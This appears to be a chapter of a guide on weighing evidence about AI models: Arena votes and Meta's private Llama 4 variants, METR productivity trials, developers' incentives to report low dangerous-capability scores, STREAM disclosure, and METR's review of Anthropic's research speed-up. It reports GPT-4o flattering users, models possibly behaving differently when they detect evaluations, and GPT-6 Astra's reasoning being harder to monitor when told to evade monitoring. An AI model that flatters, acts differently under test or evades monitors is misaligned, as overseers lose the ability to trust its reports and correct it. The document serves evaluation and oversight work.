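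A reporting scheme can help users send more useful complaints. *FLARE-AI* (2026) presents one that draws on three decades of practice in reporting software vulnerabilities. The scheme guides users through a form that adapts to their answers. It then sorts flaws into a taxonomy and produces a report that other software can read. It also has procedures for sensitive content.

If architects report a bad floor plan produced by an AI model, they should include the model's version, the date, the settings, and the instructions and files it was given, so that someone else can try to repeat the failure. Even a large collection of such reports doesn't give a failure rate, because a hundred plans without a fire exit could come from a thousand attempts or a million. A decision-maker should commission a test to measure the rate.

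### Judges whose standards rise

People also complain about models that have not changed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. They looked only at pairs of fixed model versions. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of votes calling both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair. In the fourteen pairs that voters saw often in both years, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

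The rise remained when Chen and colleagues controlled for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts, which suggests that harder questions did not cause it. It also appeared among returning voters, whom the researchers tracked by network address. Newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than newcomers in 2023. The most likely explanation is that better models had raised everyone's expectations.

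General complaints that a model "got dumber" are therefore weak evidence, because they will increase whether or not the developer has changed anything. Comparisons held up much better, with the stronger model in each pair in 2024 still winning about the same share of the votes that picked a winner. The architects could keep some drawings from an older model and ask staff to judge them alongside the new ones. If the old drawings also get worse marks than they did last year, the staff have become stricter.

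### Felt speed and measured speed

People cannot estimate AI's benefit from memory alone, because nobody sees the same job done both with and without it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial for METR to test how well software developers estimate the difference. The 16 participants had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers decided at random, with even odds, whether the developer could use AI for each one. Most of those who used it worked with the Cursor code editor and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

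Tasks took 19% longer when the software developers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

The trial's measurements also came from the developers, who recorded how long they spent on each task. Screen recordings let the researchers check whether the developers had followed the rules. The reported times were useful because random assignment allowed a comparison that the developers could not make from experience.

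The slowdown no longer seems to hold. Becker and colleagues warned that it might not apply to other settings or later models, and METR (2026) found signs of a speedup in a second trial, which began in August 2025 and included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Source of the estimate | Change in time when developers could use AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast, first trial | −39% | |
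| Machine-learning experts' forecast, first trial | −38% | |
| Developers' forecast, first trial | −24% | |
| Developers' estimate afterwards, first trial | −20% | |
| Measured, first trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Measured, second trial, ten returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Measured, second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than the trial's estimates. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The trial therefore left out many of the people and tasks for which AI helped most.

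The second trial gives no reason to think that people have become better at estimating the benefit. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, which would mean a 67% cut in time. The trial's figures can't show how much of that is exaggeration, because the survey covered different people using newer tools. But METR examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public output of two, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

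Speed can also be the wrong measure. The median gain in the value of respondents' work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question, well below the gain in speed. AI makes some tasks so quick that people do more of them than they need. An architect who now produces twenty renders in an afternoon works much faster, but a client who wanted two is hardly better off.

The partners could run a small trial of their own over a couple of months, tossing a coin to decide whether to use the AI on each suitable job and recording the hours. They should list the jobs before the toss, so that nobody can keep the tedious ones for the AI.

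### How votes become a ranking

The best-known collection of lay judgements is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote, so a famous brand can't sway it. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes the early version of this system.

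Simply counting wins would reward a model that happened to meet weak opponents. LMArena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for rating competitors from their results against each other. The probability that model A beats model B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A computer finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. If A wins 60% of its votes against B, the formula puts A about 70 points ahead. If B also beats C 60% of the time, A should beat C about 69% of the time, even if the two have never met.

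This assumes that people rank models in the same order, and often they don't. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 89,000 votes on 52 models. Grok-4, which was in the top five overall, came last among voters using Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. A practice in Cairo should therefore pay little attention to the overall ranking. The paper also emphasises that most decisive votes cancel out, but this is a weaker objection than it sounds, because a model that wins by 60 votes to 40 is still more popular even though 80 of the 100 votes cancel.

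Small differences in rating mean very little. Moondra and colleagues report that in May 2026 only 50 points separated the first model on the site from the fiftieth. They put the first model's chance of winning a match between the two at 53%, though LMArena's usual formula gives 57%. By either estimate, the fiftieth model would win more than two votes in five.

A high rating also doesn't mean the answers are correct. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) points out that preference votes favour answers that seem helpful and are a weak test of accuracy, honesty and safety. In 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users. Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users who tried it had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company had also begun training on users'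 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery.

### The two Mavericks

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download and advertised an LMArena score of 1417, which put it in second place, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Meta had submitted a different version for people to vote on, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which it described as optimised for conversation and which the public could not download.

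Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled its version experimental. But Meta had not made clear that the score did not apply to the public model. After complaints, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the paired answers. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. LMArena then tested the released version, which ranked 32nd.

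With LMArena's style control setting on, which adjusts for length and formatting, the experimental version of Maverick fell only from second to fifth. Either the adjustment removes only part of the effect of a pleasing style, or the two versions differed in more than style. In a statement reproduced in Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized", and that LMArena was changing its own policies as a result.

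Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed the reported uneven quality on early technical problems at the services hosting the models. He also denied that Meta had trained the models on benchmark test sets. That may well be true, but it doesn't address the concern about Meta submitting a special version to LMArena, which it could do without training on any test.

Yann LeCun admitted in a January 2026 interview with the *Financial Times* that Meta had "fudged" its results. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". The admission is weaker as a statement against interest because LeCun was leaving Meta to start a rival kind of AI company and regarded language models as a dead end. He had also had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, according to The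 Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. His account fits the public record on LMArena, which is much stronger evidence than the interview, but for Meta's other benchmarks it is an insider's secondhand claim.

The voters compared the answers they saw and had no financial reason to prefer Meta's. But Meta influenced the result by choosing which model they saw, and no number of honest votes on the experimental version could have corrected for that.

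### Twenty-seven private variants

A developer can also use public votes to find the version of a model that will score best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million LMArena votes and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site in the run-up to Llama 4, and that Google had tested ten between January and March 2025. A developer could see how each variant scored and release only its favourite, while the public never learned the other scores.

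The disagreement is over how much a developer gains by picking the best of many scores. Some of the gain is luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who picks the best score benefits from that noise. If those margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points above their average.

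Arena estimates a smaller boost of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says the boost fades as new votes come in. It also objected to a simulation in the paper, in which the researchers had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily. The paper gives the simulated gain as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from twenty in another, so buyers should not rely on either number.

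LMArena says that any developer may test several variants. Under the policy in LMArena (2025), a model tested before its release has a preliminary score until enough people have voted on it afterwards. This is a good remedy for luck, because a lucky variant's score will fall, but it doesn't correct for a style that voters like, since new voters will probably like it too. LMArena doesn't see this as a fault, and The Decoder quotes its view that if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". That is true for someone choosing a chatbot to talk to, but the architects would gain nothing from a model that won because it was friendly.

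Willison also objected that hiding the rejected scores deprives the public of useful information about how well each company is doing. Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score permanently and limit the number of private variants. Several of them work for Cohere, a developer that believed LMArena was showing its models too rarely, and LMArena was defending its own product. The count of 27 variants does not depend on either side's motives, and LMArena did not dispute it in its reply.

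Testimonials are the most extreme case of this selection. If a thousand people try a model early and only 2% are delighted, the developer still has about twenty enthusiasts and can easily fill a web page with five quotations. A much better model's page would look the same, so the page's likelihood ratio is close to 1. VentureBeat reports that Al-Dahle, answering complaints about Llama 4, mentioned "lots of great results" that people were getting, but he could have truthfully written that about almost any widely used model. A testimonial is more informative if it includes something a buyer can check, such as the vulnerability counts that Mozilla's engineer gave for Mythos 5.2.

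### Users' verdict on GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 with excellent scores, including 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with its own adapter. But most of the reactions that Zvi Mowshowitz collected from social media and elsewhere for his newsletter, thezvi, were negative. He concluded that Astra could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what the user wanted.

The technology publication Every tried Astra on its own coding, writing and design work. Nobody on the 30-person team who tried it switched back to Astra. The team found that it wrote worse than before and stopped too soon when asked to build a complete piece of software. People with hard, well-defined problems were much happier. One user reported that Astra had finished a mathematics project they had worked on for two months with Claude Opus 5.5, and others liked having another model give it limited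 tasks.

These reactions are compatible with the scores. A benchmark task usually has clear instructions and a definite end, so it can easily miss a model's failure to understand a vague request, such as the ones an architect's clients often make. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had more work to do on making the models "nice to work with". That admission was against OpenAI's interest and supports the users' main complaint.

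Before buying Astra, the partners should give it a loosely worded brief and see whether it finishes the job. They shouldn't conclude from the reactions that most users are dissatisfied, because nobody sampled the users.

### Why many reports can count as few

People who post about a model differ from those who only use it. Suppose a model has 9,000 satisfied users and 1,000 dissatisfied ones, and 1% of the satisfied users and 20% of the dissatisfied ones post about it. Readers will see 90 favourable posts and 200 unfavourable ones, so 69% of the posts will be negative even though 90% of users like the model. Collecting more posts in the same way would not correct this bias.

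Early reactions to a new product can be too favorable or too harsh. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that early buyers tend to like a product more than later ones do. But a new service may also have faults that soon disappear, so reactions from launch day may be out of date within a week. One mathematician in Mowshowitz's collection found Astra "basically unusable" until an update fixed it.

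Opinions also spread. Reviewers read earlier reviews, and colleagues talk to each other, so the members of Every's team did not give 30 independent verdicts. Statisticians can express this as an effective number of reports. If there are n reports and the errors in any two of them have a correlation of r, their average is only as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent reports. With a correlation of just 0.1, a thousand posts are worth about ten. With a correlation of 0.5, thirty colleagues are worth about two.

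The formula applies to opinions about quality. It matters much less for reports of a failure that someone else can reproduce, because one good example can prove the failure is real. For an overall verdict, the partners would do better to pick ten users at random who don't know each other and have them judge the same jobs without seeing the models' names. That would be about as precise as the thousand posts and would include the contented users who never post.

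## When the developer gains by reporting less capability

Regulators depend heavily on a developer's own tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid, because users can't tell them whether a model has these capabilities. The developer often gains from a low score, since a high one can lead to safeguards, delay or regulation.

Many of these consequences come from the companies' own policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, ties stronger protections to more dangerous capabilities. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to trigger the policy's Level 3 protections in May 2025, after evaluators found that it might help novices build biological weapons. Protections cost money and can delay a launch. According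 to Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, Anthropic has told investors that new models drive its revenue and that safety work competes with computing power and staff for limited funds.

A developer can also avoid an obligation by changing the policy that imposes it. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define Level 4, including the tests that would give early warning of it, by the time it reached Level 3. When Opus 4 came out, the policy had thresholds for Level 4 but no such tests. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 version was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels work. A regulator should keep a dated copy of the threshold as well as the score.

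Suppose a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, and the developer turns half of the flags into clean results. A clean result is then only about 1.7 times as likely for a harmless model as for a dangerous one, instead of 9 times. A reported flag is still 9 times as likely for a dangerous model as for a harmless one.

### How to score low without lying

A developer can lower a score just by leaving work out, while raising one usually takes extra work, such as running the test again. For example, it can allow the model a single attempt, withhold a useful tool or ignore a formatting error that spoils correct answers. An outsider can't easily tell whether the developer did this on purpose, through carelessness or for lack of time.

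The number of attempts a model gets can change its score considerably. On SRE-Bench, a model has to work out what a program does without seeing its source code. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four, while GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% in one and 99.2% within four. An attacker can often try again, so the four-attempt score is the better guide to danger.

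A regulator can't calculate the four-attempt score from the single-attempt one, so it has to ask the developer to run the extra attempts. If Sol had a 55.9% chance on every task and each attempt were independent, it would have solved about 96% of tasks within four attempts. The actual gain was much smaller, presumably because Sol kept failing the same hard tasks.

Even a developer that tries hard to get a high score may not get one. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that models may be aware of its evaluations, which limits its ability to assess their safety. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, an honest report can understate the danger.

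### Safety conclusions without an argument

In 2025, critics objected that the model reports, or system cards, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly did not support the companies' conclusions about safety. The scores often looked high, and the companies seldom explained why they were reassuring or what score would have changed their conclusions.

OpenAI gave its o3 model four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did well on one and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but it did not explain how it knew that o3 could not already do so.

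In another case, Meta concluded from its own cybersecurity tests that a model lacked dangerous skills. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, and the model's success rate on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. The researchers agreed with Meta that the model wasn't dangerous, but Meta's tests had not established this.

Companies have conceded some of these problems. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, though it believed the effect was small. Google DeepMind recalculated one result to allow several attempts, which raised the score from about 0.15 to 0.72. Neither concession shows that a company wanted a low score, but a regulator who relied on the original numbers would still have underestimated the models.

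### What STREAM asks developers to disclose

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard that would make such gaps easier to see. They developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers benchmarks of chemical and biological capability. It has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

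| Part of the report | What the developer should state | What readers can't judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The danger in question, any result that would rule it in or out, and a sample question | Whether a low score is reassuring |
| Test and grading | The number and type of questions, and how the developer checked the grading | Whether faulty grading lowered the score |
| Elicitation | The exact model, the active safeguards, and the prompts and tools | Whether the model could have done better |
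| Performance | Typical or best scores, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and results under other conditions | Whether luck or one poor setting explains the score |
| Baseline | How human experts did, or another comparison | Whether the score is high or low |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would disprove it, forecasts, time for review and disagreements | Whether any result could have changed the verdict |

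The entry about safeguards matters because a grader may count a model's refusal as a failure, even though someone who gets around the safeguard could get the answer.

Some details would help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give these to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and include that party's statement in the report. They also point out that STREAM grades the reporting, not the test. A developer could therefore get full marks for describing a poor test perfectly, but readers could at least see that the test was poor.

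In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before STREAM existed. For most tests, two of the three researchers scored the report separately, and then all three settled disagreements. They also invited the companies' safety teams to dispute the results.

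Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in part or in full by at least one report, but no single report came close to meeting that many on any test. The best results were 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one o3 test and 11 of 23 for one Opus 4 test, while Gemini's report never met more than 5 of 19. None of the three reports gave a sample question, full details of elicitation or concrete conditions that would disprove its conclusion.

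The omissions changed how dangerous the models looked. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one of the six.

On a virology test, OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and its predecessor o1, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had asked the models for a single correct answer. SecureBio, which made the test, later asked them to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. The easier single-answer format had probably hidden the improvement. SecureBio's recommendation came out after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have followed it, but a note about the format would have warned readers.

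### Company risk reports in 2026

Outside scrutiny of Anthropic has improved. The company now publishes periodic risk reports that argue for an overall conclusion about danger. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed one on sabotage after reading the unredacted version. In May, METR (2026) reviewed another and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion that AI automating research posed very little risk of catastrophe. Among other problems, the argument relied on a weak staff survey and left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work.

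Anthropic's next report, published in August, was unusually frank. It disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of the company's safety filters, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also had its own model, Mythos 5, compare a draft section with internal records, and published the model's criticisms. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the model called a section "more reassuring than the full record supports". Although a developer's model is no substitute for an outside reviewer, Anthropic had little to gain by publishing that criticism.

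However, the underlying tests have become less useful. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence, because its models had nearly solved the best tests of the relevant skills. A reader of the August report therefore had to rely more on Anthropic's judgement than on scores. These examples come from one company, and they don't show that reports in general now meet more of STREAM's criteria.

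### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The August report concluded that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI lets the company make two years' progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its AI development. A low estimate of the speed-up therefore favoured the company, because it meant these measures were not yet due.

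METR examined the claim from 12 August to 29 October and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, staff surveys and counts of code, and interviewed about 15 people. Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

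METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. One important piece of evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the extracts in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

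The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic trained three stronger models between July and October without releasing them. An evaluator with ordinary customer access would have seen only the public models. From those, the evaluator could still have argued that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

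METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Its best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of AI in research. Staff who used the strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive. METR found such reports hard to interpret, which is unsurprising because programmers in its earlier trial felt faster but were slower.

The philosopher Toby Ord offered the strongest objection that Rodriguez found. He argued that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were not METR's main evidence, only the part that Anthropic had not redacted. That may be right, but readers would have to trust evidence they cannot see. From the public scores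 alone, a cautious reader could reasonably settle on a figure well below 2.

There are some reasons to trust METR's judgement on the rest. Its staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they were not simply confirming what they already believed. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including an analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. It warned that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal.

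Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons are plausible, but because they support the same redactions, outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic removed for safety and how much to protect its business. A regulator could ask to read the full report under a duty of confidentiality, much as STREAM recommends for dangerous details.

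METR also compared the August risk report with a private version and other internal data. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The report had put the speed-up at "less than a factor of 2", and METR's analysis of Anthropic's private numbers gave 1.97.

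If that figure already held in August, Anthropic's statement was literally true. But a reader who knew only that the figure was between 1 and 2 might have guessed 1.5, and so thought that a result at the very edge of the threshold was comfortably below it.

The cause of the speed-up matters when progress is this close to the threshold. If Anthropic's progress was twice as fast as before, and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level. A company could honestly argue that this was below the threshold, but Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, read the same policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

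The error favoured Anthropic, and it took an outsider with unusual access, METR, to find it. This does not show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, since a company determined to hide the acceleration would be unlikely to have given METR the data.

### The same speed-up, described to investors

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and its descriptions of the speed-up changed within days. On 2 November it amended its prospectus to warn that it might soon meet its threshold, though it had not identified any current model as doing so. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* adds that the company admitted it had not always recognised past accelerations promptly. On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Anthropic announced in another amendment that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate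 of progress, rather than on observations of current models.

Investors may have welcomed this news, even though it looks like a statement against interest because meeting the threshold brings expensive obligations. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that AI that improves AI is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Someone buying shares on that basis would want to hear that the plan was working.

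Companies also have a legal reason to disclose danger in a prospectus, since investors may sue over a risk the company left out. Anthropic devoted about 80 of its 261 main pages to risks, while SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, devoted about 38 of 277. Wang and Soni note that few companies, if any, have warned investors that their technology could cause human extinction. But such a general warning is weak evidence about any particular model, because Anthropic could have included it whatever its latest tests showed.

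The announcement about the threshold is stronger evidence because it is specific and brings obligations. But it doesn't independently confirm METR's estimate, because both rely on Anthropic's internal data. METR had also just made it harder for Anthropic to deny the acceleration. And by relying on expected progress, Anthropic could accept that it had met the threshold without withdrawing what it had written in August.

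Anthropic has published much larger numbers elsewhere. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's programmers were producing eight times as much code as before they had coding agents, a figure that helps Anthropic sell coding agents. Anthropic cautioned that this "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. The figure is compatible with a much smaller speed-up in research. In one of METR's (2026) scenarios, AI makes coding at least 23 times as fast, but researchers use much of the saved time for other work, so they produce eight times as much code while their overall productivity rises by a factor of only 2.75. The pace of progress may rise even less, because it also depends on factors such as computing power.

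### A danger rating on a launch page

OpenAI announced in September that GPT-6 Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Without its usual safeguards, Astra could use previously unknown flaws to run code in well-protected browsers. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards. At launch, Astra refused advanced tasks such as writing a demonstration attack, and extra checks could pause legitimate work. These restrictions make the product less useful to some customers, so the rating put OpenAI at a commercial disadvantage.

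The rating was also good advertising. OpenAI put it in a launch announcement that listed cybersecurity among Astra's strengths and featured the model's perfect score on ExploitBench. A security company reading the page would learn that Astra was exceptionally powerful and that OpenAI planned to loosen the restrictions for defenders within weeks.

A warning can lose most of its value as evidence if it also brings the developer publicity. In the earlier example, a reported flag favoured danger by 9 to 1. If a developer seeking publicity declared danger after half of its clean results, and never hid a flag, the ratio would fall to about 1.7 to 1. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this, and others can check some of the findings behind the "Critical" rating. Astra discovered two unknown vulnerabilities during one test, and OpenAI reported them to the software's maintainers, who can confirm that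 the flaws are real. Their confirmation would be better evidence than the rating itself.

OpenAI admits on the same page that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that told the models to evade monitoring. It partly attributes this to Astra's greater control over what it writes, which is a flattering explanation. But few customers would choose a model because its developer finds it harder to supervise, so the partners can accept this finding almost at face value.

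| Subject of the claim | Audience | Answer that helps the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's skill at attacking software | Security customers | High |
| Astra's skill at attacking software | Officials deciding on restrictions | Low |
| The speed-up in Anthropic's research | Readers checking it against the safety threshold | Low |
| The speed-up in Anthropic's research | Investors | High, though it brings obligations |
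| How easily people can monitor Astra's reasoning | Customers and officials | Easily |

Before discounting a developer's claim or giving it extra weight, a decision-maker should ask what the developer would have gained or lost by reporting the opposite to the same audience. The answer may be unclear when one announcement reaches customers, investors and regulators at once. In that case, the decision-maker should ask for the test results behind an admission rather than give it extra weight just because it sounds alarming.

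## Combining the evidence into a decision

By now the architecture partners may have a developer's test result, an outside evaluator's report and a few users' accounts, and these may disagree. Their evidence scheme needs a rule for combining them and a standard for how sure the partners must be before they hand over any work.

The standard depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose accepting an incapable model would do the practice three times as much harm as rejecting a capable one. Accepting is then better on average only if the model is more than three times as likely to be capable as incapable, which means the probability that it is capable must be above 0.75.

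### A second source for the floor-plan test

The developer's reported pass had a likelihood ratio of only 1.7, so it raised the partners' probability that the model can draw floor plans to their standard from 0.3 to 0.43.

An independent evaluator now runs its own test, which is as accurate as the developer's, and reports the result whether it is a pass or a fail. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises the partners' belief from 0.43 to 0.87. A fail has a likelihood ratio of 1/9 and lowers it from 0.43 to 0.08.

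If poor elicitation makes capable models fail half the time, a fail has a likelihood ratio of only 0.56, and the partners' belief drops only to 0.29, almost back where it started. A pass on the same test would still have a ratio of 5 and raise their belief to 0.79, because poor elicitation doesn't help an incapable model pass.

### Rankings, gates and weights

A decision-maker can combine these reports in three ways. Under a strict ranking, they follow the highest-ranked source that has reported and ignore the rest. Under a gate, a qualified source must first establish certain facts, and then all the evidence counts. Under case-by-case weights, the decision-maker judges how strong each report is and adds it to the others, as the partners have just done.

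| What the partners have | Belief | Strict ranking | Gate | Weights, with a standard of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's pass alone | 0.43 | Accept | Wait for an outside test | Get an outside test |
| The same, plus an outside pass | 0.87 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| The same, plus an outside fail | 0.08 | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| The same, plus an outside fail with poor elicitation | 0.29 | Reject | Reject | Test again, properly |

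The best argument for ranking the evidence is that an applicant can't outweigh an outside test with any number of testimonials. Applicants also know in advance what will count, and a busy official can apply the rule in minutes.

Ranking outside evidence above developers' claims means preferring a careless outside test to careful work by the developer. In July 2026, anyone following this ranking would have put GPT-5.6 Sol's ability at the 7.8% it scored in ARC Prize's harness and disregarded OpenAI's evidence that two ordinary settings tripled the score on the public games. They would also discard a developer's admission of failure whenever an outsider reported a pass. And if only the developer has reported, its claim is accepted by default because no higher-ranked evidence is available.

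A gate requires outside evidence before evaluators consider the developer's own claims, which limits what the developer can achieve by argument alone. Disability law requires clinical findings before considering a person's account of pain for the same reason. A gate works best when a wrong approval would have serious consequences and a competent tester can settle the question. It works badly when no qualified evaluator exists or the developer won't give one access, since a good model may then wait indefinitely. A failed outside test also blocks approval even if the test was badly run.

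Schemes for assessing AI should require a qualified source for favourable findings but not for unfavourable ones. If a client notices that a model's floor plan has no door to the bathroom, that should count against the model even if the client is not a qualified source. Likewise, a developer should need outside evidence to show that a model is safe, but anyone should be able to report a reason for concern.

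Case-by-case weights make the fullest use of the evidence. The same evaluator's fail can be worth 1/9 in one case and 0.56 in another, a difference that neither a ranking nor a gate can represent. The 2017 disability reform moved towards this approach for medical opinions. But the weights look more exact than they are, and an official who wants to approve a model can choose generous ones.

The partners can check how much their guesses matter. An outside pass leaves them at 0.97 if the developer converts none of its failures into passes, and at 0.79 if it converts all of them. Both are above 0.75, so they don't need to know how honest the developer is. To limit discretion, they can write down their weights before seeing any results. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) requires this of anyone who combines the framework's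 eight ratings into one score.

For most AI decisions, the best of these designs seems to be a gate for favourable findings with weights behind it. The gate protects against a persuasive applicant, and the weights let an official who suspects a faulty test order another instead of accepting the result.

### Sources that share their mistakes

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the sources' errors are independent. Passes on two separate, sound outside tests have a combined ratio of 81, which would raise the partners' belief from 0.3 to 0.97 even without the developer's claim. If the second evaluator reused the first one's harness, tasks and grader, and therefore always gets the same result, its pass adds no evidence. The combined ratio stays at 9, and the partners' belief rises only to 0.79.

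Most cases fall in between. Suppose the second evaluator's result repeats the first half of the time and is independent otherwise. After one pass, a second is 95% likely if the model is capable and 55% likely if it is not. That ratio of 1.7 is the same as for a pass from the developer that turns half of its failures into passes. The second evaluator's report therefore adds little evidence, even though the evaluator is honest.

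Sharing a harness can also count unfairly against a model. If two evaluators report a fail from the same poor harness, applying the factor of 0.56 twice would lower the partners' estimate from 0.43 to 0.19. If both fails have the same cause, the partners should apply it only once, which gives 0.29.

The same problem arises when a developer has tuned its model to the test items. An outsider who reuses the developer's floor plans will confirm the pass, but the model may have passed both times because it had already seen the plans.

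The customers' reports are not independent, because the developer chose the customers. If the partners gave each of five satisfied customers a modest likelihood ratio of 2, multiplying the ratios would give 32 and raise their belief from 0.3 to 0.93. But the true combined ratio is close to 1, as it is for any testimonials a developer selects.

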